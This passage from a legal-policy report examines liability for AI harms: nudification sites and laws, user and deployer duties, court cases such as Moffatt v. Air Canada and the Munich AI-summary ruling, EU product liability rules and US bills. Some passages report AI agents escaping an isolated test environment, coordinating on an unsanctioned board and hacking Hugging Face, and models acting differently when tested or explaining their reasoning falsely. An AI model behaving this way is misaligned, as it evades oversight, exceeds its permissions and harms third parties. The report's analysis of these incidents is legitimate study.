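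The study also provides little evidence about the effects of enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The criminal offence took effect three weeks after the House vote, and the 48-hour removal duty began long after the data end. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that any of the forums was removing material. They measured something closer to the effect of an announcement, combined with one closure.

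Enforcing the removal duty would affect the three forums differently. Website A has no formal removal procedure, and its hosting records suggest a connection with Belize. Website B already complies with many removal requests and publishes a list of more than 700 people and companies that have made them. Posts on the image board disappear by themselves within days, often before anyone can process a complaint. A notice-and-removal law therefore works best on a site like Website B, which already removes much of what people ask it to.

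Some companies further up the chain did react. A model-sharing site that people had long used to make sexual deepfakes tightened its rules days before the House vote. Card processors later stopped serving it, and it switched to cryptocurrency payments. The site that closed had opened a week after Reddit banned a forum for deepfakes.

### The size and shape of the market

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, counted 181 websites that let people make nude images or videos from photographs of real people. Together they had more than 40 million visitors a month, and the largest had nine million. The count includes purpose-built sites and general editing and face-swapping sites without safeguards. It leaves out anything that an ordinary search engine cannot find, so the real market is probably much larger.

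On 1 April 2026, 163 of the sites appeared to be available from the UK. The offence of creating or requesting an image had by then been in force for nearly eight weeks. That offence applies to users, so it gives site operators no direct reason to leave. ISD's count predates the supplier offence, so it is a baseline for judging that law.

ISD found that hosting for the sites was highly concentrated, and that a smaller number of connected groups ran many of them with shared hosting and branding. An authority that closed sites one at a time would keep pursuing the same operators under different names. Action against a shared host could affect dozens of sites at once, unless the operators quickly found another host.

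Payments are less promising. Many sites display the logos of well-known payment firms to reassure customers, but the money often goes through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Some sites, and most of the tools on the messaging service Telegram, accept Telegram's own currency, which people can buy through the Apple and Google app stores. Apple and Google therefore handle some of this trade's money without listing the tools. Images can cost as little as $1, so the price is unlikely to deter users.

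Of visits to the ten largest sites, 52.4% came from people who went directly to the address, a quarter from search engines, 16.1% from links on other sites, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display advertisements. Removing these sites from search results would therefore do little to stop regular users, but it might stop new ones, since some people who now go directly must first have found the site by searching. Advertisements bring in little traffic but are easy to remove. Meta had promised to act against them, yet ISD found more than 600 identical advertisements for nudification tools aimed at British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025.

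App stores seem to have made more progress, although the evidence is inconsistent. In November 2025, the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps specifically for making nude material in the Apple or Google stores, and concluded that the stores had successfully banned them. But when ISD searched the two stores in March 2026, it easily found nudification apps. By June the same searches no longer produced them, so both companies had apparently acted. The two organisations may have used different search terms, or developers may have brought the apps back under vaguer descriptions after November, in which case the apps may return again.

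### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024, before most of these laws existed, San Francisco's city attorney brought a civil suit against the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first six months of that year. By June 2025 ten of the sites had closed or stopped serving Californians, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and give up the business.

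That is a good result for one city's lawyers using existing law, and it shows that some operators can be found. It is less clear that the lawsuit reduced the number of images. A site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else, and Californians can use sites the lawsuit did not name. The 16 sites had averaged about 33 million visits a month. In October 2026 the ten largest sites had more than 38 million. The two figures cover different sets of sites and may have been measured differently, but there is no sign in them that the top of the market had shrunk.

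### The first day of the EU ban

On the morning the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still available in Germany and Italy, according to an analysis by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz of Agora Digitale Transformation (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). These sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only site that appeared to have gone was subject to Estonian law, and that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned the research. This fits the move of sex advertising to foreign sites after the American closures.

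Mantzarlis and Shultz also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid undressing a real person. None refused it because of its content. Eight started processing it without payment, and six produced a nude image for free. The sites mainly relied on users to confirm that they had consent, through checkboxes and pop-up warnings. That reliance is hard to reconcile with the EU requirement that such a service be able to demonstrate consent.

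The test cannot prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the picture did not exist. A site could claim, however implausibly, that it would have recognised and refused a photograph of a real person. Regulators will have the same difficulty. Mantzarlis suggests either giving regulators full access to how the sites process uploads or creating a safe harbour that would let testers use real photographs donated for the purpose.

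The sites still depended on mainstream companies, including Cloudflare and Google, and at least two appeared to send photographs to an open-weight model from Alibaba. The European Commission has started with the larger firms, which have offices in Europe and business they could lose. It announced in *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had used the Digital Services Act to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep the tools off their services.

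National authorities will mostly be responsible for pursuing the sites themselves. Cooley explains that the EU's AI Office supervises a system when the same company built both the system and its general-purpose model, which would generally include a chatbot like Grok. A small site that runs on somebody else's model falls to a national regulator, and some of these regulators are barely ready. Germany's has more than 40 new posts for all its AI duties, while Ireland's AI office is five months old. The Austrian Green party said that Austria had not yet named an authority (Grüne, 2026). Lena Schilling, the party's member of the European Parliament and a past target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras.

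One day is far too short to judge a law, and the companies' answers to the Commission may lead to more than the ban has so far. A fine of seven per cent of turnover is a serious threat to Apple or Google, but an anonymous operator abroad can ignore any fine.

### Measuring the effect on victims

Visits and posts are only indirect measures of harm. Shultz and colleagues came closer to measuring it directly by searching for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures and similar material. They found 50 members, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online. Twenty-two members, possibly including some of those eight, had pages that put their portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool. Most of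 the remaining results were traces in search engines, including entries for sites that had already lost their domains. The researchers therefore want search engines to delete every result for a site once the authorities have seized it.

A survey like this would be more useful if researchers repeated it every few months with the same names and websites. It would still miss most victims, because the requests on the image board were mostly about private individuals whose names nobody is searching for.

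The British laws offer a better chance to separate the effects of punishing users and suppliers, because only the user offence was in force between 6 February and 29 June 2026. Researchers with weekly data could compare British visits to nudification sites with visits from similar countries before either offence took effect, while only the first was in force, and after both were. The Grok episode would complicate the comparison, because it came just before the first offence and its publicity may have changed demand everywhere. British users on a VPN would also appear to be in other countries, which would make both laws look more effective than they were. Regular surveys asking people whether someone has made a fake intimate image of them would avoid the VPN problem, though many victims never find out.

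## The share of end users and deployers

Laws against requesting sexual deepfakes are unusual because they punish the request. With most other harmful output, a user becomes liable only by using or sharing it, under the same law that would apply if they had written the text themselves.

### When a user is already liable

A person who sends scam emails commits fraud even if a chatbot wrote them. In England, even keeping a saved draft is a crime if prosecutors can prove it was meant for fraud, because it is an offence to possess an article for use in fraud and the law counts electronic data as an article. Asking a chatbot how to make a poison is usually too early a step to count as attempted murder, but the stored conversation would be strong evidence against someone who went on to poison a person.

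Defamation works in much the same way. Someone who asks a chatbot about a neighbour and gets a false accusation defames the neighbour by posting it online, but not by reading it. Saying that an AI wrote the accusation is no defence.

### Terms of service

AI companies also put responsibility on users by contract. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for instance, made users responsible for keeping their content lawful and required them to check output before relying on it or sharing it. The terms capped OpenAI's liability at $100 or the user's fees for the past twelve months, whichever was greater.

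Such terms bind only the people who accept them, so a neighbour whom the chatbot falsely accuses can still sue the company and is not bound by a $100 cap. Consumer law also limits the terms. In the UK, for example, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

Terms of use are fairly well suited to dealing with misuse, because the user knows what the output is for and can comply by not requesting it. If they request it anyway, the company can easily close their account without going to court, though this is a weak penalty for someone who can open another.

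When a model malfunctions, the same terms require users to notice errors that look like correct answers. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, cite research showing that people rely heavily on a model's answer even when it is false. They add that a model may invent sources or attribute a made-up claim to a real one, so the links beside an answer do not prove that it is correct. A user who read every source would lose most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

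Professionals are the main exception. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer knows how to check a case, can do it in minutes and owes the court that care. A customer asking a furniture shop's chatbot about wall fixings has no comparable expertise, quick way to check the answer or duty to do so.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

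It is harder to decide whether a person who sets an AI agent a task should be liable for what it does. Suppose someone asks an agent to order twelve boxes of printer paper and it orders 12,000. Reed and colleagues point to a model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law commission, which is a non-binding template for national legislatures. It makes the person using the system responsible for the order unless the seller knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A seller delivering to a small flat should probably have realised this, but a wholesaler supplying an office might not have noticed.

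If the agent harms a third party, the user will not normally have the intent that a serious crime requires. According to Reed and colleagues, civil liability for a failed machine or a misbehaving human agent depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions the person took. A user can set a spending limit, give the agent access only to the accounts it needs, and insist on approving anything that cannot be undone. A user who gives the agent every password and tells it to do whatever it takes has a much weaker defence.

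Even a careful user cannot predict an AI agent's behavior as well as an employer can predict that of staff. Reed and colleagues note that an agent may mistake correlation for causation or tolerate risks its user would not, and that its explanation of its own reasoning may be false. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, therefore asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties.

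Schneier would treat an AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it, so a company would be bound by what its AI does as it is by what its staff do. This is close to strict liability. It gives users who already take every sensible precaution no reason to take more care, but it does give them reason to use agents less, or only where the benefit justifies the risk. The argument is stronger for a company that replaces employees with agents to save money than for a private person using one to buy paper. A private person is also less likely to be able to pay. Bills on rogue agents focus on developers instead.

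### How often a company can be named

If the user is anonymous or penniless, the victim needs to find a company to hold liable. Allmendinger and colleagues classed 3,828 of the 9,001 AI incidents they studied as misuse or the work of malicious actors. In 1,706 (45%) of these, the records named no organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system. For example, scam victims often know that a voice was fake but not which program made it.

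The 1,901 incidents that the researchers matched to company filings all involve a named company, because an incident without one has no filings to match. Misuse makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, so a study of listed companies alone would miss most misuse.

The 45% figure is probably too low for AI misuse generally, since the databases rely on news reports and journalists have more to write about when they can name a company. It also doesn't measure how often the user could be named, because the researchers did not count private users as deployers. Naming a company does not make it legally responsible. In many of the fraud cases, a third party or a user had misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook.

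### A chatbot's promise to a grieving passenger

When a business offers an AI system to the public under its own name, the business is easy to identify, and courts have mostly treated the system's statements as the business's own. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and claimed the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

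Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the correct policy on the linked page. According to the tribunal, it also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

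The decision does not bind other courts and involved a small sum, but its reasoning is persuasive. If an airport clerk had given the same answer, nobody would have suggested suing the clerk instead of the airline. A chatbot has no money, so treating it as a separate defendant would leave the customer unable to collect compensation.

### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

The Munich regional court's ruling on Google (LG München I, 2026), dated 28 May and reported in the press in June, went further because the victims had not used the AI system. The claimants were a Munich publishing house and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines. In January 2026, people who searched Google for the company's name with the German word for "scam" saw an AI-written summary above the results. The summary linked the publishers to fraud and subscription traps, and stated that they often changed names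 and web addresses and did not unlock digital content that customers had paid for. The publishers said it had mixed in facts about unrelated companies. Nobody disputed that Google's autocomplete suggested the search to people who typed the company's name.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. On 10 February a search still produced similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company of that kind.

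Google argued that it ran a search engine and only displayed other people's information automatically. German law treats a search engine as an indirect participant, liable only once somebody has told it of an obvious violation, and Google said the complaints had not shown one. It also said the statements had some basis, since customers had complained online about unfulfilled subscriptions and unjustified payment demands.

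The court held that the summary was Google's own content and that Google was directly liable for it. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the judges thought a list of links shows what others have written, while the summary was a new account with claims that appeared in none of its sources. Earlier courts had spared search engines a general duty to monitor because the internet would be unusable without them. The summaries aren't essential in this way, since the links already make the internet navigable. The court also did not accept that readers should have checked the answer themselves.

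A second reason for the old protection is that a search company cannot investigate what strangers write on millions of pages. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court answered that Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. This is a version of the least-cost avoider argument. Publishers could only complain after the event, and readers had no reason to suspect a mistake, but Google had both the summary and its sources.

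The court granted an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and refused to limit it to Germany. It rejected a small part of the application. The publishers had not asked for damages, and the court awarded none. According to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), Google said that it disagreed and planned to appeal, and that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors".

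German courts have not all agreed. On 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by the law firm Grünecker, the judges thought users understand such a text as a summary of other people's websites, for which the search company provides only the technical framework. The Berlin and Munich cases involved different areas of law, which explains part of the difference, but the courts also disagreed about how readers understand the summaries. Vetrugno lists rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that lean towards Munich's view. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question for all of Germany.

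Google both built the model and offered the summaries, so the Munich court did not have to decide between developer and deployer. It relied on the facts that Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. A newspaper that uses a purchased model to put summaries on its website has introduced a system but does not control its algorithms. *Moffatt* suggests that introducing the system is enough for liability, at least towards the newspaper's own readers. The tribunal made no finding about who had built Air Canada's chatbot, and the airline had given it no information about how the system worked.

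### A vendor as the employer's agent

Deployers and their suppliers can both be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, an American firm. All his applications were rejected, one in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he sent it. American law forbids employers and their agents to discriminate, and Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

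In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the main claims in *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed. The judge ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated their traditional job of rejecting candidates to its software. The judge distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others. In May 2025 the judge let Mobley seek out other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates or makes hiring decisions, and neither ruling decided whether it does.

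Agency makes the vendor liable in addition to the employer. This helps when hundreds of employers use the same software, because an applicant can bring one case against the company that could correct the fault everywhere. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because a company that sells access to a language model has not taken over a customer's hiring, even if the customer uses the model for that.

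### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

Even before any harm occurs, the EU AI Act imposes duties on businesses that use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or judges creditworthiness. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sets out what Article 26 requires of these deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, give it relevant data, monitor its performance and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must stop using it if it poses a risk. Some must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. EU legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules.

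The Munich court noted that the Act adds only a right for victims to complain to the supervising authority. The duties could still matter in a negligence case, however. A bank that kept no logs and trained nobody would struggle to convince a judge that it had been careful, and the logs may be a rejected applicant's only way to find out what happened.

A deployer can also become a provider, with the much heavier duties of a company that puts a system on the market. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the furniture shop started using its customer-service chatbot to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even without changing the code. The duties would fall on the shop because it controls how the chatbot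 is used, and the company that sold the chatbot could not have tested it for a use it did not know about.

A business that trains a purchased model further is in a less certain position. Teichmann calls for guidance on when this creates a new model with a new provider, and gives the example of a start-up adapting an open model for legal advice. For general-purpose models, guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 offer a rough test of whether the extra training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few start-ups would come close to that threshold, and those that exceed it need to document only their own changes. The test does not determine whether the finished product is high-risk.

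### A model of errors that experts could catch

These rules leave open whether a deployer or a developer should pay when both could have prevented an error. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this question for a professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or architect, who uses generative AI (the "operator").

The operator chooses between a safe option, worth 0, and a risky one, such as surgery. The risky option is worth V to the operator, but with probability q it harms somebody else by H and damages the operator's reputation by d. In De Chiara and colleagues' example, V is 4, H is 20, d is 4 and q is 0.3. Without advice, surgery is worse than the safe option, because its expected value, counting both harms, is 4 − 0.3 × (20 + 4) = −3.2.

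The AI system recommends one of two options. Its accuracy is the probability that it has sound information and is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is right half the time. A system with an accuracy of 50% is therefore right 75% of the time. The operator can check a recommendation at a cost k of 0.2, which exposes a share m of 80% of hallucinations. An operator who finds one chooses the safe option.

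The developer can act too, by investing in accuracy before it sells the system. The operator knows roughly how good the technology is in general but can't see how much this developer has spent on accuracy.

Suppose the accuracy is 50% and the AI recommends surgery.

| | Operator does not check | Operator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that surgery goes ahead | 100% | 67% |
| Chance of harm | 12.5% | 2.5% |
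| Operator's gain if the operator is liable | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| Operator's gain if the developer is liable | 3.50 | 2.37 |
| Gain to society | 1.00 | 1.87 |

An operator who has to pay for the harm will check, which is also best for society. If the developer pays, the operator gains more by proceeding without checking, since an error would harm only the operator's reputation. De Chiara and colleagues prove that operator liability always gives the operator the right incentives at this stage.

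Under operator liability, the developer spends nothing on preventing errors, because it owes nothing for them and buyers will not pay extra for an investment they cannot observe. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in prevention, but the operator stops checking. Operator liability is therefore the better rule only if it leads to checking that would not otherwise happen.

Checking can be worthwhile only if

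m/k ≥ q(H + d) / (V × [q(H + d) − V])

In the illustration, the left side is 4 and the right side is about 0.56, so checking easily meets the condition. If checks cost too much or catch too little, making operators liable leaves the system as unreliable as before and does nothing to compensate for that.

The answer also changes as the technology improves. The next table applies the model to the same numbers at several levels of baseline accuracy, which is a system's accuracy before the developer invests. The last two columns show the average gain each time an operator consults the AI.

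| Baseline accuracy | Liable operator's behaviour | Accuracy if the developer is liable | Gain if the operator is liable | Gain if the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Does not use the AI | Not worth selling | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Checks | 63% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 65% | Checks | 76% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 80% | Checks | 89% | 2.04 | 2.19 |
| 90% | Trusts the AI | 98% | 2.36 | 2.60 |

Below about 65%, checking by the operator is worth more than the developer's investment. Above that level, the developer should be liable, even though checking by operators would still be useful up to about 89%. When the risky option is a good bet even without advice, developer liability is always better, because the operator follows a favourable recommendation without checking under either rule.

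When operators get better at catching errors, a liable developer may invest less, since fewer errors lead to a claim. More accurate technology can also lead operators to stop checking while checks are still useful. De Chiara and colleagues consider a compromise in which the developer is liable if the operator checked, and the operator is liable otherwise. This keeps the operator careful and gives the developer a reason to invest, but it also encourages checks done only to shift the blame, such as a doctor clicking "reviewed" on every screen. Courts would also need evidence of what the operator checked and found.

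The model treats the developer as a single seller and assumes that whoever is liable can pay, which is reasonable for insured doctors but less so for a freelancer. Its numbers are illustrative, so a legislature could not adopt 65% as a threshold. The model also assumes that an expert sees each recommendation before anyone acts on it. Nobody at the furniture shop reads the chatbot's answers before customers do, so monitoring there means testing the chatbot before launch, reading a sample of conversations and following up complaints. Making the shop liable is useful to the extent that it leads the shop to do this work.

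A further result is that operator liability would give both developers and operators the right incentives if buyers could see how accurate a system was, because developers could then charge more for better systems. Hay and Spier reached a similar conclusion about customers who can pay for the harm they cause. Independent accuracy tests for particular professional uses would therefore strengthen the case for making operators liable.

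### Small deployers that cannot inspect the model

A shop with ten employees has neither the access nor the expertise to examine the AI model it rents. Reed and colleagues observe that firms often keep the flaws they discover in a model to themselves for commercial reasons. Larger businesses may be no better prepared. In the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, developers had already disclosed that type of risk to investors 58% of the time, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed the system. These deployers may have covered AI under a general warning about defective products, or may not have thought about it.

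Supporters of deployer liability argue that a deployer can prevent most of the harm its chatbot does without inspecting the model. Air Canada lost its case because its chatbot contradicted the airline's published policy, an error anyone at the airline could have found by asking the chatbot. A shop can test its chatbot on customers' 50 most common questions before launch, stop it from answering questions about safety, and have it link to the refund policy instead of paraphrasing it. The shop can also decide not to have a chatbot. The developer can do none of these things for each of its customers.

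Testing has limits. If a shop asks 300 varied questions and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. But a 1% error rate would still mean 100 wrong answers in 10,000 conversations. Developers can also change a model without telling the businesses that use it, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

A negligence rule deals with much of this difficulty, because a shop that tested its chatbot, read the complaints and corrected the mistakes would not be liable for a rare fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. The EU AI Act helps unevenly with the information problem. A developer must give documentation on its model to firms that build systems with it, and a firm that builds a high-risk system must supply instructions to the businesses that use it. A shop that buys a ready-made chatbot to answer questions about sofas has no such right,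 so it has to ask for documents in the contract, and a small customer may have to accept whatever the seller offers. Some sellers do offer protection. Microsoft, for example, has promised to cover paying customers if copyright owners sue them over its AI's output.

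## The share of model developers

A business that rents a language model has to accept what the model learned in training. The developer chose the training data, and could have left out material that helps people make a poison or a fake nude. The developer can also teach the model to refuse certain requests, test it before release and watch for misuse on its own service. When the developer corrects a fault, every business that uses the model gets the correction.

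The developer is often the least-cost avoider of faults in the model itself. Suppose 20,000 businesses use a model that sometimes invents the dose of a medicine. If each spends $300 a year guarding against this, they spend $6 million a year in total. Retraining the model for $2 million is cheaper, and it also protects the customers of businesses that would have done nothing.

The developer knows much less about what happens to the output. Someone may ask for a polite email telling customers to confirm their account details, and the developer can't see whether a bank or a fraudster will send it. A fraudster can also split a job across several companies' models so that each request looks harmless. If a software firm has built its own product on the model, the developer may see only requests from that firm's account.

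Testing before release can miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them and to behave differently. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests, which no deployer could have run itself, couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Europe's new product liability rules

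The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Systems on sale before then stay under the 1985 directive it replaces until their maker substantially modifies them. Both directives make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but the new one settles an old dispute by treating software as a product, including AI systems that customers download or use online. Strict liability will therefore cover a website chatbot in the EU, whereas the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it probably does not in England.

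The victim still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts will consider its foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. One wrong answer will not automatically make a chatbot defective, because nobody can reasonably expect it to always be right. Judges will have to decide how many mistakes are too many, which is similar to asking whether the developer was careful enough.

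Makers of defective components are liable as well. If a firm sells a medical app that runs on a rented model, and the model outputs a made-up dose that injures a patient, the patient can sue the firm and probably also the model's developer, since the definition of a component includes intangible items and connected services. A business that puts its own name on someone else's product and presents itself as the maker also counts as a manufacturer. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the Union, which partly solves the problem of defendants the court can't reach.

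The directive makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. For AI, these rules may matter more than strict liability, because only the developer can examine how its model produced an answer.

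Companies have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may abolish this defence for some products. It is narrower for an online service, because the relevant period lasts as long as the company controls the product. A developer that could have discovered a fault in 2028 cannot rely on what it knew at launch in 2027.

The directive does not cover many of the harms that AI causes. It compensates individuals only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost money on an air fare, the Munich publishers, whose reputation suffered, or a job applicant whom a program unfairly rejected.

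A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of those people with claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Victims of defamation or discrimination by AI therefore still depend on the separate laws of the EU's 27 member states.

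### Chatbots and suicide

The United States has no federal product liability law for software. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay sceptical of broad liability, explains that software makers have largely avoided tort claims by selling their products "as is" and disclaiming responsibility in their terms. Tort law has mostly concerned physical harm, and lawyers have struggled to define careful software development. The essay adds that since 1998 an influential guide for American judges has recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, a test closer to negligence than to strict liability.

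Bereaved parents have brought the most important tests of this position. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired the founders. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including one that Google had supplied a component. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

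In January 2026 the companies told the court that they had agreed to settle Garcia's case and several brought by other families. The terms are not public. No jury decided whether the design was defective, so later claimants can cite the 2025 ruling only as persuasive authority. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* calls such lawsuits warranted, but doubts that courts and states know enough or are uniform enough to set clear standards while safety practices are still changing.

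Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Other families and users filed seven more suits against the company in California that month.

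These cases are hard to classify as misuse or malfunction, but they weaken the usual defence that developers can't see how their models are used. Character.AI and OpenAI ran the chatbots themselves and could have examined every conversation. OpenAI had also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a fault that parents had no way to discover. Terms of use that forbid teenagers to discuss self-harm do little to protect those who discuss it anyway.

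### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unlike the suicide cases, in which a user was talking to the chatbot, the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, involved no outside user. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Hugging Face announced on July 16 that a swarm of AI agents had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI identified the agents as its own. OpenAI had been testing them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. More than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 carried out the attack.

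Hugging Face chose not to sue, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Private liability works only if victims go to court, and a company may have commercial reasons not to sue a large firm in its own industry. State reporting laws didn't make up for the lack of a lawsuit, because California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only the most serious incidents, such as those causing more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty under these laws to disclose the attack.

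California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants the court to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order changes to its business and take away the profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The case is weeks old, and no court has ruled on the claims.

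A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as safe streets or clean water. Public nuisance claims suit states because a state can seek to prevent future harm without proving how much each victim lost. Courts have disagreed about extending these claims to products. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld one against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer. OpenAI's position differs from that of the defendants in both cases because it had not sold the agents to anyone when they attacked. It was both developer and operator, so it can't easily blame a customer.

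Criminal law is hard to apply to the break-in. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly or intentionally gained unauthorised access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit who would not use the Act as it stands, since nobody at the AI companies had told the agents to hack anyone. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the attack would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The privacy lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that a company can plead ignorance only the first time, because after several incidents it knows what its agents may do.

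Kajunju's argument is more useful in a negligence case than in a criminal one. If a company knows that a harm may happen, the harm is foreseeable and a careful company has to guard against it, but that knowledge does not by itself show that the company intended the harm.

### What Congress is considering

The Trump administration would rather rely on liability than on new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better. But legal experts told Eastland that those laws may be too weak, and that few precedents show how careful a developer has to be or how much of the blame should fall on the user. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to settle these questions.

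| Proposal | Who could be liable | For what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers | Defective design, failure to warn and similar faults | In the Senate since September 2025 |
| Senate talks on a duty of care | Developers of the most capable models | Failing to design against catastrophic risks | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by agents | Senators announced it on October 1, 2026 |
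| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm that agents cause to third parties | House discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |

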